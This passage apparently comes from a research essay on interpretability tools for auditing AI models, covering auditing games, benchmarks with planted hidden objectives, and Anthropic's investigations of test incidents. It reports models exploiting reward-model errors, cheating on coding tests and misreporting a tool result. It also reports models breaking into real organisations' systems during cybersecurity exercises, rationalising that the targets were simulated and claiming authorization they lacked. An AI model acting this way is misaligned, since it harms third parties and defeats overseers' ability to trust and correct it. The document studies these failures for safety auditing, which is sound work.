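The model seemed confident that the user was a Russian speaker before the message contained good evidence of it, which suggested to the researchers that training had taught it to look for such users. They suspected that some of the fine-tuning data came from conversations in other languages, with the users' messages translated into English but the replies left as they were. A model trained on these examples would learn to infer a user's native language from slight oddities in the English and reply in that language. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

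Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report that Anthropic removed or corrected the faulty examples, and they give no rates of language switching before or after a fix. The system card, published three months earlier, mentions neither the faulty data nor a fix. It attributes the behaviour to "earlier versions" of the model, so the released version may no longer switch languages, but other changes during training could explain that. The case therefore identifies a cause that Anthropic could have corrected, but provides no evidence that a correction worked.

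In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, Anthropic states that this data caused the switching. The paper more cautiously presents the data as corroborating the hypothesis. The match is persuasive because the researchers predicted an unusual fault and then found it. A direct test would be to train one version of the model with the faulty examples and another without them, and compare how often they switch.

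It is also unclear how much the NLA contributed. Staff who knew only the behaviour could probably have found the same examples by searching the fine-tuning data for English prompts with foreign-language replies. The NLA did give the staff a reason to suspect translated prompts specifically, and to blame the training instead of the word "vodka". But nobody compared the two methods, so it is unknown whether reading the activations was faster.

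Even so, this may be the clearest published case in which investigators started from a known behaviour, looked inside the model and found something they could fix, in this case a fault in the data. There was no hidden objective, so a lab looking for one would have been searching for the wrong thing.

In a similar case from the same paper, Opus 4.6 kept giving a wrong answer to a maths problem (48, for example) even though its own working repeatedly produced the right one, 24. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorised problems with incorrect answers, and they report that the NLA helped trace the behaviour to its training data.

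### Pointing an NLA at the planted bug

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. An agent's transcript can easily be longer than that, so the lab needs to know which parts to examine.

Sampling tokens at random works poorly. In a blackmail test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote openly that it suspected a test. The researchers ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each response, which could be thousands of tokens long, and found this suspicion less often than they did by reading the responses. The lab's replays can help by pointing to a short stretch of text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) also extended NLAs to combine activations from several layers and positions and to work better on long transcripts, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language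 Autoencoders*. This improved results on auditing tasks such as catching a silent fabrication, but they found that training an NLA for longer can make it worse at some of these tasks.

The choice of which token's activations to read can change the conclusion. In another test of Opus 4.6, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool that testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 as if the tool had returned it. Anthropic found active features related to deception and investigated whether the model meant to deceive the user. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result, not earlier. An attribution graph showed that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and had relied more on that result than on the tool's. The model seems to have registered the discrepancy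 as it answered, without planning to deceive anyone. Investigators who had read only the description at the answer could easily have concluded that the deception was planned.

The lab should also have a hypothesis before it counts anything. NLA descriptions are long and full of stray details, so anyone who reads hundreds of them looking for something sinister will probably find it. If the lab suspects the agent planted the bug to avoid being watched, it can decide in advance which words or themes would support this, and which would support an innocent explanation such as a misread specification. The first few descriptions can suggest these hypotheses, as they did in the Russian case, but the lab should test them on other replays.

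An NLA also offers a way to test a hypothesis by steering. Researchers edit the description, run the original and the edited version through the reconstructor, and use the difference between the two results as a direction:

$$\Delta = \hat h(z_{\text{edited}}) - \hat h(z)$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a prompt in which the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and added the resulting direction at a single token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random direction. This is good evidence that the description had captured something the model was using, because the edit didn't simply promote the word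 the model went on to write. But the original behaviour was fragile and didn't appear through Anthropic's public interface. In a separate test, an edit meant to change the rhyme of a couplet from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

Finally, the lab needs a control text, because some themes also appear in descriptions of ordinary transcripts. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested, they also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work. Both were conversations about designing tests.

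Before the edit, the activations are the same in both halves of a contrast pair, so any difference between their descriptions would come from the verbalizer's random sampling. The sound half therefore can't serve as the control for that part, and the lab needs a matched control instead, like the message with champagne in place of vodka. For the planted bug, the lab could give the agent an equally difficult edit in a file unrelated to monitoring. If the descriptions mention avoiding oversight just as often for that edit, the lab should discount them.

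## What auditing games show about finding a planted cause

After a real incident, nobody can look up the right answer. A feature, some NLA descriptions and a steering result could all point to the same cause of the planted bug and still be wrong. In an auditing game, researchers plant the cause themselves, so they can mark an investigator's answer as right or wrong.

In the best-known game, from 2025, three of four human teams found the hidden objective in a model that others had trained to exploit reward models, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. People can't repeat the game once they know the answer, so researchers have since replaced them with AI agents, which can investigate the same model many times with different tools.

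Most of these games are blind audits. They measure how often an investigator with a given tool finds the flaw, but the lab wants to know how much the tool helps after the lab has caught its agent planting a bug.

### One motivation behind many odd habits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the 2025 game to test their NLA. The target is a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. It puts chocolate in recipes, asks for tips, breaks coding conventions and has dozens of other odd habits. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace the extra rhymes produced by the same kind of model.

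The model was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper that listed 52 preferences all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, like a preference for chocolate, and others were dangerous, like an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences without admitting it.

To win, the investigator must find the single motivation behind the model's habits, not just list them. The model has these habits because it knows they exploit documented errors in reward models. Anthropic reports that an investigator with an NLA won 12–15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Without an NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

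This is a clear advantage, but the investigator still failed in at least 85% of its runs, and some conditions were favourable. The researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer often described individual habits but didn't mention reward models. The SAE used the same layer as the more successful NLA, so the choice of layer doesn't explain why the NLA did better. But a lab investigating a new incident wouldn't know which layer to read, so it should expect a lower success rate.

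The researchers also changed the grading rules, because the old ones gave too little credit to reports based on the model's internals instead of its training data. The change seems reasonable, since the aim was to test whether investigators could succeed without the data, but it means the size of the advantage depends partly on how the reports are graded.

The biggest difference from a real incident is that this model had been trained on a plain-English description of its own motivation. The NLA's training text contained none of the synthetic documents, but the NLA began as a copy of the target, so its weights already held what the target had learned from those documents. A lab could start an NLA from its own agent in the same way. But that agent may never have been trained on anything that explains why it plants bugs, and then the NLA would have no ready-made description to recover.

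Unexpectedly, the investigator did better when it could search only the text from the first stage, which included the invented paper, than when it could search all the training data. It tended to assume that misalignment came from the later stage, so when it had all the data, it mostly searched the wrong part. Having an NLA still raised the win rate when the investigator could search all the data, but gave no benefit when it could search only the first-stage text.

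When the investigator succeeded with the NLA, it typically began by getting the model to show one of its habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe. It then ran the NLA over that response and found descriptions of the habit as a known reward-model bias, most often at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. This amounts to a short targeted audit inside a blind one. Starting from a confirmed behaviour would have let the investigator skip the first step, but that might not have saved much work, because the NLA's descriptions sometimes mentioned the Oxford study even on generic prompts that brought out no habit.

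The NLA mainly helped investigators connect a habit to its cause, which is the work that remains after an incident. It didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

A tool can also reveal a model's behaviours without revealing their cause. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. With the add-on, an open copy of the hidden-objective model reported 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but its answers never mentioned the aim of scoring well with reward models. A tool like this could show the lab what else its agent does wrong without explaining the bug.

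### AuditBench

AuditBench, released in February 2026, covers many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, which gave them 56 models. They trained the model on either conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or documents that described it, and then trained it not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

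With chat alone, the investigator identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the target's internals. It used a second model to write many passages of raw text, which the target continued outside the usual chat format. Of two similar tools, one had the target write the user's next message and reached 53.2%, and the other forced the target to begin its answer with particular words and reached 51.6%.

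The five white-box tools did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training, the rate stayed at about 34%. After the stricter training, the white-box tools lowered the investigator's average success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering the target towards honesty cut the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

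Much of the raw-text tool's success probably comes from how the researchers made the models. It found the behaviour in over 80% of runs on models trained on documents, perhaps because a model continuing raw text can reproduce the kind of document it was trained on. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and given the stricter training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. A real agent probably hasn't been trained on thousands of documents about its own misbehaviour, so the results on the hardest models may be a better guide to auditing one.

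Shenoy and colleagues later reported a 59% success rate on AuditBench for their add-on, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. However, the current version of the AuditBench paper gives 58.0% for the raw-text tool, so the add-on's lead may be only about one point.

Some effects were much larger than these averages. One model was sceptical of regulating AI, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone on the version of the model that was easiest to audit. With SAE features it succeeded in 8 runs, because it saw features for AI governance and criticism of government and then asked about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and 15 with the raw-text tool.

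Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped reveal this. But when the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

### Why good tools did not help the investigator

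Some tools produced good evidence in separate tests but didn't improve the investigator's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Investigators often neglected the tools or used them badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered a basic version of the raw-text tool, the investigator never used it. When the investigator could choose the first words of the target's answer, it often chose words the target would probably have written anyway. Tools that automatically generated many varied inputs did much better.

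Noisy tools also led investigators away from methods that would have worked. When the investigator could read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool, it questioned the target only about a third as often as without them. In half of these runs, it used its questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that it would rarely have raised otherwise. Models steered towards honesty caused a similar problem by admitting to misalignment they didn't have.

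Finally, investigators could have the right evidence and still not think of the right hypothesis. One model wrote code that returned the expected answers to particular tests instead of solving the problem. Its SAE features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue. The investigators responded by asking generic questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

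A confirmed behaviour should reduce all three problems. The lab knows which moment in the transcript to examine, can ignore leads unrelated to monitoring code, and can interpret a feature for test formats in light of what the agent did. That is a good argument for targeted audits, but AuditBench can't test it, because the behaviour is what its investigators have to find.

AuditBench therefore measures how well tools help investigators discover misbehaviour, which the lab with the planted bug has already done. Its success rates are at best indirect evidence of how well the same tools explain misbehaviour. The game with the hidden motivation is more relevant, because an investigator who knows about the chocolate still has to work out why it is there.

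### Ten labelled decisions

The closest match to a targeted audit is *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, April 2026), a benchmark in which the investigator gets examples of what the model did and has to work out the rule behind them.

Researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying cars, choosing films or breaking a safety policy. Each input had ten fields, and each model followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of those fields. For example, a model might break the policy only if oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70.

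A third of the models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully. Another third learned to give a confident explanation based on fields that had no effect, such as whether the user had authorisation. The rest learned no explanation. This lets the researchers check whether a tool reveals anything the model wouldn't have said if asked.

The investigator received ten inputs with the model's decision on each, plus the output of one tool for the same inputs. It wrote down a rule, and a second model used that rule to predict the decisions on 90 new inputs. The results below are the percentages of correct predictions:

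| What the investigator had besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

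Each figure has a margin of error of about two points. Asking the model worked best when it explained itself truthfully, while the gradient-based tools did best when it gave a false explanation or none. Plain gradients measure how strongly the decision responds to small changes in each field, and relevance patching gives a more refined estimate of how much each field contributed. The logit lens, which translates activations at intermediate layers into likely next words, gave no reliable benefit. Neither did SAE features or circuit tracing, which builds attribution graphs.

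To see what each tool was measuring, Zhong and colleagues also calculated, for five fields in the car-buying task, how much of the variation in the tool's scores depended on whether the field was in the hidden rule. This added 56% to the variation explained by the field's identity and value for relevance patching, but only 2% for the logit lens, where the field's identity explained 47%. The logit lens mostly showed that the model had read about a field such as horsepower, whether or not that field affected the decision.

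The lab could make the same mistake with its agent. When the agent edits monitoring code, its activations will represent monitoring whatever its reason for the edit. A tool that only identifies what the activations represent therefore can't show whether monitoring was the reason.

The SAE result is also a warning about attribution, because the SAE tool in the table selected features by their gradients, much as Dupre la Tour and Mossing do, and gave no benefit. But the tool didn't compare good and bad outputs from the same starting point, and it used an existing SAE for Gemma that may have had no features for the newly trained rules. The failure therefore doesn't rule out attribution on contrast pairs, but it is a reason to test that method on models with a known cause.

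A formal result in the same paper shows when a tool can help at all. Let $D$ be the labelled decisions, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on it. If $\text{Acc}^\star$ is the best accuracy that anyone could achieve with the listed information, then

$$\text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^\star(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

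Here $I$ is the information the tool's output gives about the decision beyond what the other sources provide. If the transcript contains everything the tool would reveal, $I$ is zero and the tool can't improve the best possible prediction. It could still help a real investigator who has overlooked something in the transcript.

That qualification matters for Pando because its investigators didn't use all the information in the ten decisions. A simple program that took a majority vote among decision trees consistent with those decisions scored 77.1% on models with no explanation and 78.5% on models with a false one. It used no interpretability and nearly matched relevance patching on the models with false explanations. But the program was built with the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree, which the lab could not assume about its agent.

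Relevance patching helped most when examples were scarce. With three labelled decisions, it improved accuracy by about 10 points on models with no explanation or a false one. With ten, the gain was 4 to 5 points, and it kept shrinking as more were added. This is encouraging for a lab with a single transcript, and it suggests that labelled examples and better tools can partly substitute for each other.

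The gains were also hard to extend. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the investigator. It found no new kind of useful signal, and its best version beat relevance patching by only one or two points.

Pando is much easier to investigate than a real incident. The investigator is given a list of all ten possible causes, and the model outputs only yes or no. The lab would have no such list for the planted bug.

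### From planted rules to natural behaviour

Researchers created all the flaws in these games on purpose, usually with a short round of extra training. Narrow training can leave traces that make a flaw unusually easy to find, but the source of the training data also matters. Szablewski and colleagues used the same training methods to plant a fixation on submarines twice, once with existing data and once with newly generated data. The models mentioned submarines about equally often, but those trained on the generated data were consistently harder to interpret. In a separate test, shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

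Extra training can also damage a model in ways that the games don't measure. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) examined 80 of the Pando models. These models had lost about 14% of the original model's score for chat quality, and a grader could easily tell their reasoning from the original's. The researchers retrained the models on the same rules with a gentler method, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The logit lens's results improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most.

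Pando may have underestimated the logit lens by testing it on damaged models. The evidence is only a correlation, but the same researchers found a similar pattern in 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues, where the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more general knowledge.

Szablewski and colleagues found that planting a quirk during a model's original training often made it harder to read, while Wang, Bau and Wallace found that models closer to the original were easier to read with the logit lens. Both conditions would apply to an agent that picked up its habit during ordinary training, and one may make the habit harder to read while the other makes it easier. It is therefore hard to predict how tools will perform on a real agent.

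The October study also includes an audit that starts from examples of the misbehaviour. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to take shortcuts on medical questions. Some models favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose low doses for Asian patients. The investigator began with ten of a model's answers. Three came from cases where the bias applied, two from cases with the relevant patient detail changed, and five from unrelated medical questions. The investigator was told that the model might be biased, but not which answers showed the bias.

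The researchers made sure each group had a similar share of correct answers, so the investigator couldn't find the bias just by studying the mistakes. The investigator could then question the model and ask for honesty steering, SAE features or the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers. A grader scored each report from 1 to 5, across 163 models.

All three tools improved the scores on the models with the racial bias. On the models with the age bias, the tools tended to lower the scores, and steering reduced the average by 0.21. The models with the racial bias mentioned race as a reason in 79% of their biased answers, so the investigator could often find the cause by reading the answers. The models with the age bias mentioned age in only 9%, so a lab would most want the tools to help with those models.

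In one failure, a tool misled an investigator that already had the right examples. One case described a patient taking valproic acid, but when the researchers steered the model towards honesty, it wrongly said that the patient was taking lithium. The investigator decided that the model might habitually prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder, and in one run it spent all its remaining turns on this idea. It never tested whether the patient's age mattered. Without steering, the investigator had at least noticed that the model preferred aggressive treatment.

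However, when the investigators had only chat, they used an average of just 3.4 of their 15 turns, so more persistent investigators might have found more, with or without the tools.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

In the August 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, the agents that gained nothing from reading activations were explaining behaviour that nobody had planted. The researchers found this behaviour by running open models on a large set of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. They could still score the agents' predictions because they knew which edits to the prompts had changed the behaviour.

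Some agents could use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times before each prediction. An edit counted as making a difference if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if the change was at most 15 points.

On 1,294 edits for Gemma-3-27B, the tools changed the agents' score by between −0.012 and +0.004, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was the same with prediction agents from three companies. Claude Fable 5 optimised the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but this produced no improvement either.

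The tools influenced the agents' predictions, but misled the agents about as often as they corrected them. The tools' output usually described both what the edit changed and the resulting behaviour, without connecting the two. When the edit mattered, the NLA's output identified the change as the cause of the behaviour only 0.6% of the time.

This helps explain why the same kinds of tools do better in auditing games. A planted quirk often appears in the activations as a concept unrelated to the prompt, such as reward-model bias in a conversation about omelettes, so an investigator can win by looking for concepts the prompt doesn't mention. The causes of natural behaviour are often already in the prompt, like the misleading parameter names behind one model's coding mistake, so they don't stand out.

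The tools might do as well as they do in auditing games if someone had deliberately trained the agent to sabotage monitoring code, but the lab would face a harder task if the agent planted its bug because of a line in the project's instructions.

However, all three tools in the study read activations, and none estimated how much each part of the input contributed to the output, as the gradient-based methods that worked best on Pando do. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations may not contain enough information to show what caused what. Attribution might therefore still help with natural behaviour, and the study's edits would be a good way to test this.

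They also excluded any tool that changes the prompt or the activations, because using one would come close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict. A lab would have no reason to accept that restriction. The behaviours they studied had causes they could test by editing the prompt. Interpretability might be more useful where no clean edit exists, for example when investigators want to know whether a model suspected a test without saying so, but a tool's output is also much harder to check in those cases.

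Karvonen and colleagues found that a description of the behaviour is often enough to guess the cause. They described four cases from the NLA paper to two older Claude models, without revealing what the NLA had shown, and asked for five possible causes. For the model that answered English prompts in Russian, Claude Opus 4.1 included the faulty training data in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did in six. For the model that kept giving a wrong answer to a maths problem, both included a memorised wrong answer in their first three guesses every time.

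In these cases, the NLA probably wasn't needed to think of the cause. This makes a tool that only suggests ideas less valuable, and it means a confirmed behaviour can be informative even before anyone looks inside the model. The NLA can still be useful, though, because the lab has to work out which of several plausible guesses is true.

### The comparison that is still missing

None of these games runs the same tool with and without the label. Investigators in AuditBench and the hidden-motivation game never receive the confirmed behaviour. Investigators in Pando always receive the model's decisions, as do the agents without tools that they compete against. The same is true of the study of natural behaviour. In the medical audit, the investigator has examples of the bias but doesn't know which ones they are. *Distill to Detect* (2026) tells its investigators to look for a biased preference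 without naming the subject, but it gives every investigator this hint, so its results can't show how much the hint helps.

The hidden-motivation game would be a good place to run the missing comparison. Investigators would play under four conditions, with or without an NLA and with or without a transcript in which the model adds chocolate to a recipe. Those with the transcript would know that the behaviour was confirmed and unwanted. The grader would give credit only for the motivation, so that the label couldn't give away the answer. If $S$ is the success rate in each condition, the quantity of interest is

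$$(S_{\text{label + tool}} - S_{\text{label}}) - (S_{\text{tool}} - S_{\text{neither}})$$

A positive result would mean the label makes the tool more useful, while a negative result would mean the label already provides some of the information the tool would, as the shrinking gains in Pando suggest. The researchers should also record how many questions the investigator asks before it first states the right cause, because a label might make the search faster without making it more successful.

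Low success rates mean that measuring this effect takes many runs. Suppose investigators succeed 3% of the time with neither the tool nor the label, 13% with only the tool, 10% with only the label and 30% with both. The tool then raises the success rate by 20 points with the label and 10 points without it. The researchers would need about 350 runs in each of the four conditions for an 80% chance of detecting that 10-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. All 1,400 runs would use a single model, so the researchers would also need to test models with other hidden causes and different kinds of training.

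The medical models are an easier place to start because the researchers already have the models, tools and graders. They would only need to tell half of the investigators which three answers came from cases where the bias applied. They could also give some investigators three wrongly marked answers to measure how much wrong labels mislead them. A real lab might have this problem if its graders mislabelled some of its replays.

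## What interpretability added in real incidents

Nobody had planted the behaviour that Anthropic had to explain in the summer of 2026, so its investigators had no known cause to check their findings against. They had almost everything else they could want, including full transcripts, the weights, several related models and the training data. In September, Anthropic published an assessment that applied interpretability tools and ordinary behavioural methods to the same transcripts, so readers can check what interpretability added.

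### Four break-ins during tests

The incidents happened in cybersecurity exercises, where a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a piece of secret text. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access. In fact it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises, and four models got into systems that belonged to real organisations:

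- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated system after its own target went offline. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
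- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to quit, but the command didn't work. It then entered a third party's machine.

Anthropic found the first three by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth while collecting transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found nothing else as serious. All of this relied on records of what the models did. Anthropic used interpretability only after it had confirmed the behaviour, so these were targeted audits.

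### How Anthropic revised its first account

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. The report relied heavily on what the models had written. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then decided that the internet was a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates, and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Anthropic concluded that the model had acted on a false belief. The company was also somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without prompting.

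A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment failures. One was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted evidence to fit their belief that they were in a simulation. The other was a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic was still using edited replays and interpretability tools to find out how much the models had known.

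The September assessment kept both diagnoses, under the names "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", and Anthropic withdrew July's strong claims about what Claude had believed.

The internal research model's encouraging decision to back off may have been luck. When researchers replayed the model from that moment, it backed off again within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. They discovered this without looking inside the model, but they would have missed it if they had read only the original transcript.

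### Claude Mythos 5, method by method

Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most, and it is the model on which the company used the widest range of methods. The main results are:

| Method | Quantity measured | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copies of the model read each tool output alone | Outputs judged to come from a real system | 79% | 1% in the original reasoning |
| Follow-up questions, described as private | Answers admitting possible real harm | 27% | 13% without that description |
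| Replays with added evidence of a real system | Replays that say the target may be real | 88% | 11% without the evidence |
| The same replays | Replays that act outside the exercise | about 45% | about 45% without the evidence |
| Template lens | Token positions with words of uncertainty, where the model calls its surroundings simulated | 11.6% | 8.2% in matched controls |
| NLA on the original reasoning | Actions with a "this is real" signal, where the model calls its surroundings simulated | 44 of 234 | none reported |
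| NLA on answers to follow-up questions | Answers with a stable signal of rationalization | 103 of 2,430 | none reported |

The 79% and 1% figures aren't fully comparable. The researchers asked the fresh copies whether each output looked real, whereas the original model was working on a task and ignored the question for 27% of the outputs. The original model also had some reason to expect a simulation, since its prompt had told it to expect one and it had started in one. Anthropic doesn't report how often fresh copies would call the output of a convincing simulation real. If they often would, part of the 79% reflects only how realistic these exercises look.

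The follow-up questions give stronger evidence of bias, because they track one model over time. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it answered yes about 88% of the time. That rate fell to about 15% by action 250, and the model almost never answered yes when it published the package, at around action 1,400, even though the evidence that the internet was real had been growing throughout.

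Pressing the model further didn't help much. When it conceded some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the concession and said the environment was certainly a simulation. It stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7%.

The edited replays are the most informative result about what drove the behaviour. Researchers restarted the model before it had done anything harmful and again just as it was about to commit to the plan, each time adding signs that the target was real, such as genuine certificate details. At the second point, the model became far more likely to write that the target might be real, but it acted outside the exercise just as often. If July's explanation had been complete, weakening the model's stated belief in a simulation should have made the harmful actions rarer.

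The model's beliefs still affected its actions in the extreme case, when a line in the tool output stated outright that the host was on the public internet. It then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Both results fit the reading that Mythos 5 may have been willing to go ahead unless it was certain that the target was real. That would be reckless even if the model wasn't lying about what it believed.

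The model's own recent activity also had a large effect on whether it stopped. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own work followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the internal research model and Opus 4.7.

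### What the activations showed

The white-box results concern the narrower question of whether Mythos 5 privately doubted the simulation it kept describing. The answer matters because a model that hides its doubts needs different treatment from one that has persuaded itself to drop them.

The template lens was the only one of the three white-box measurements on Mythos 5 that had a control. Words like "probably" and "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in the controls, although the model had not written any such words. The difference is in the expected direction but small. The uncertainty may have been about something else, such as whether the next step would work.

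Researchers used the NLA to examine the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the NLA's descriptions contained a signal that the environment was real. They checked that the surrounding text didn't contain the word "real" or question the simulation, since the signal could otherwise have come from the model's own words. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page, while the NLA described a real one.

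That check doesn't rule out that the NLA may have inferred by itself that the page is real, for example from an activation that carries the name of a well-known payment company. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the model and never sees the transcript, so it is in much the same position as the fresh copies that judged 79% of the outputs to be real. The word "real" is also ambiguous, because it may only mean that the checkout page works.

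The internal research model provides some evidence against this worry. It was also on the real internet, and white-box analysis of its reasoning found no sign of an unspoken belief that its surroundings were real, except at one point in the transcript. If NLAs always indicated such a belief when a model visited real websites, the signal should have appeared there too. But the two models handled different systems, and Anthropic gives no rate for the internal research model. Running Mythos 5's NLA on a simulated exercise would be a more direct control.

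The last measurement came from Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions. Among 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, 103 had a stable rationalization signal, meaning that the signal appeared on at least 10 tokens of the answer in at least three of five NLA runs. In one description, the model was "building a justification for continuing".

Anthropic itself gives a benign reading of these descriptions. In these answers the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, and probably would have carried on afterwards. An NLA that describes this as building a justification may just be summarising the text. On that reading, the NLA's descriptions of the 103 answers reveal nothing a reader of the transcript couldn't see.

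### A control for the internal research model

Anthropic did use a control when it studied the internal research model. Researchers asked the model 300 times whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. It said no 225 times but continued anyway in 210 of those cases, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. Using the NLA, the researchers found a stable rationalization signal in 10 of the 210. They then ran the same search on answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and chose to stop, and found no reliable signal.

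The control shows that the NLA doesn't describe every answer as a rationalization, but it is still weak evidence because Anthropic doesn't give the number of control answers. If they were just the 15 remaining refusals, there would be a 48% chance of finding no signal in them even if the true rate were the same in both groups.

The control also doesn't test the benign reading, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. An answer in which the model stops contains no argument for continuing, so an NLA that merely summarised the text would find nothing there either. The researchers needed answers in which the model correctly argues for continuing. An exercise with no internet connection would provide many of these, because the model's argument that it is in a simulation would be true.

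The one exception in the original transcript came after the model had established that its internet access was real. From then on, the NLA consistently described the model as constructing reasons to continue. Other methods found a similar bias. During a long stretch of deliberation, the model treated 31% of its evidence as pointing to the real internet, while a fresh copy judged 66% of the same evidence that way. The model also at least partly admitted the bias every time researchers asked about it directly, so the NLA agreed with a conclusion that researchers could also get by asking the model.

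Researchers also used replays to find conditions that changed the outcome. The model backed off in every replay when they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and in none when the statement was that the internet was simulated. It backed off in 14% of replays with a neutral opening, compared with 5.5% with no edit, so inserting any text at all may have had some effect. In another version, researchers changed a few lines of the prompt to let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then always gave up within four turns of finding its target offline.

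### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

The Opus 4.7 incident has the clearest explanation of the four, and Anthropic reports no white-box results for it. The model wrote that its target was a real website. Adding a record that the company had existed for years made little difference, since the model had already identified the website as real. It acted against the company in about 69% of unedited replays and about 67% of replays with the record.

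Whether Opus 4.7 accessed the company depended on what it was told about permission. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the company from the exercise's network. When the target returned a page stating that access was not permitted, the model's rate of access fell to about 23%, and most of that access was only reading pages or data. A firm note from the user reduced the rate to zero. When researchers asked whether it had authorization, it said yes 75% of the time, but when they asked who had granted it, it always admitted that it had no authorization.

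In this case the investigators formed a hypothesis from the chain of thought and tested it by editing the transcript, much as *Model Incrimination* recommends. The hypothesis was falsifiable, and it also suggests stating in every prompt which systems are in scope, a precaution Anthropic had already included in its August guidance for outside testers.

### How much the white-box evidence counted

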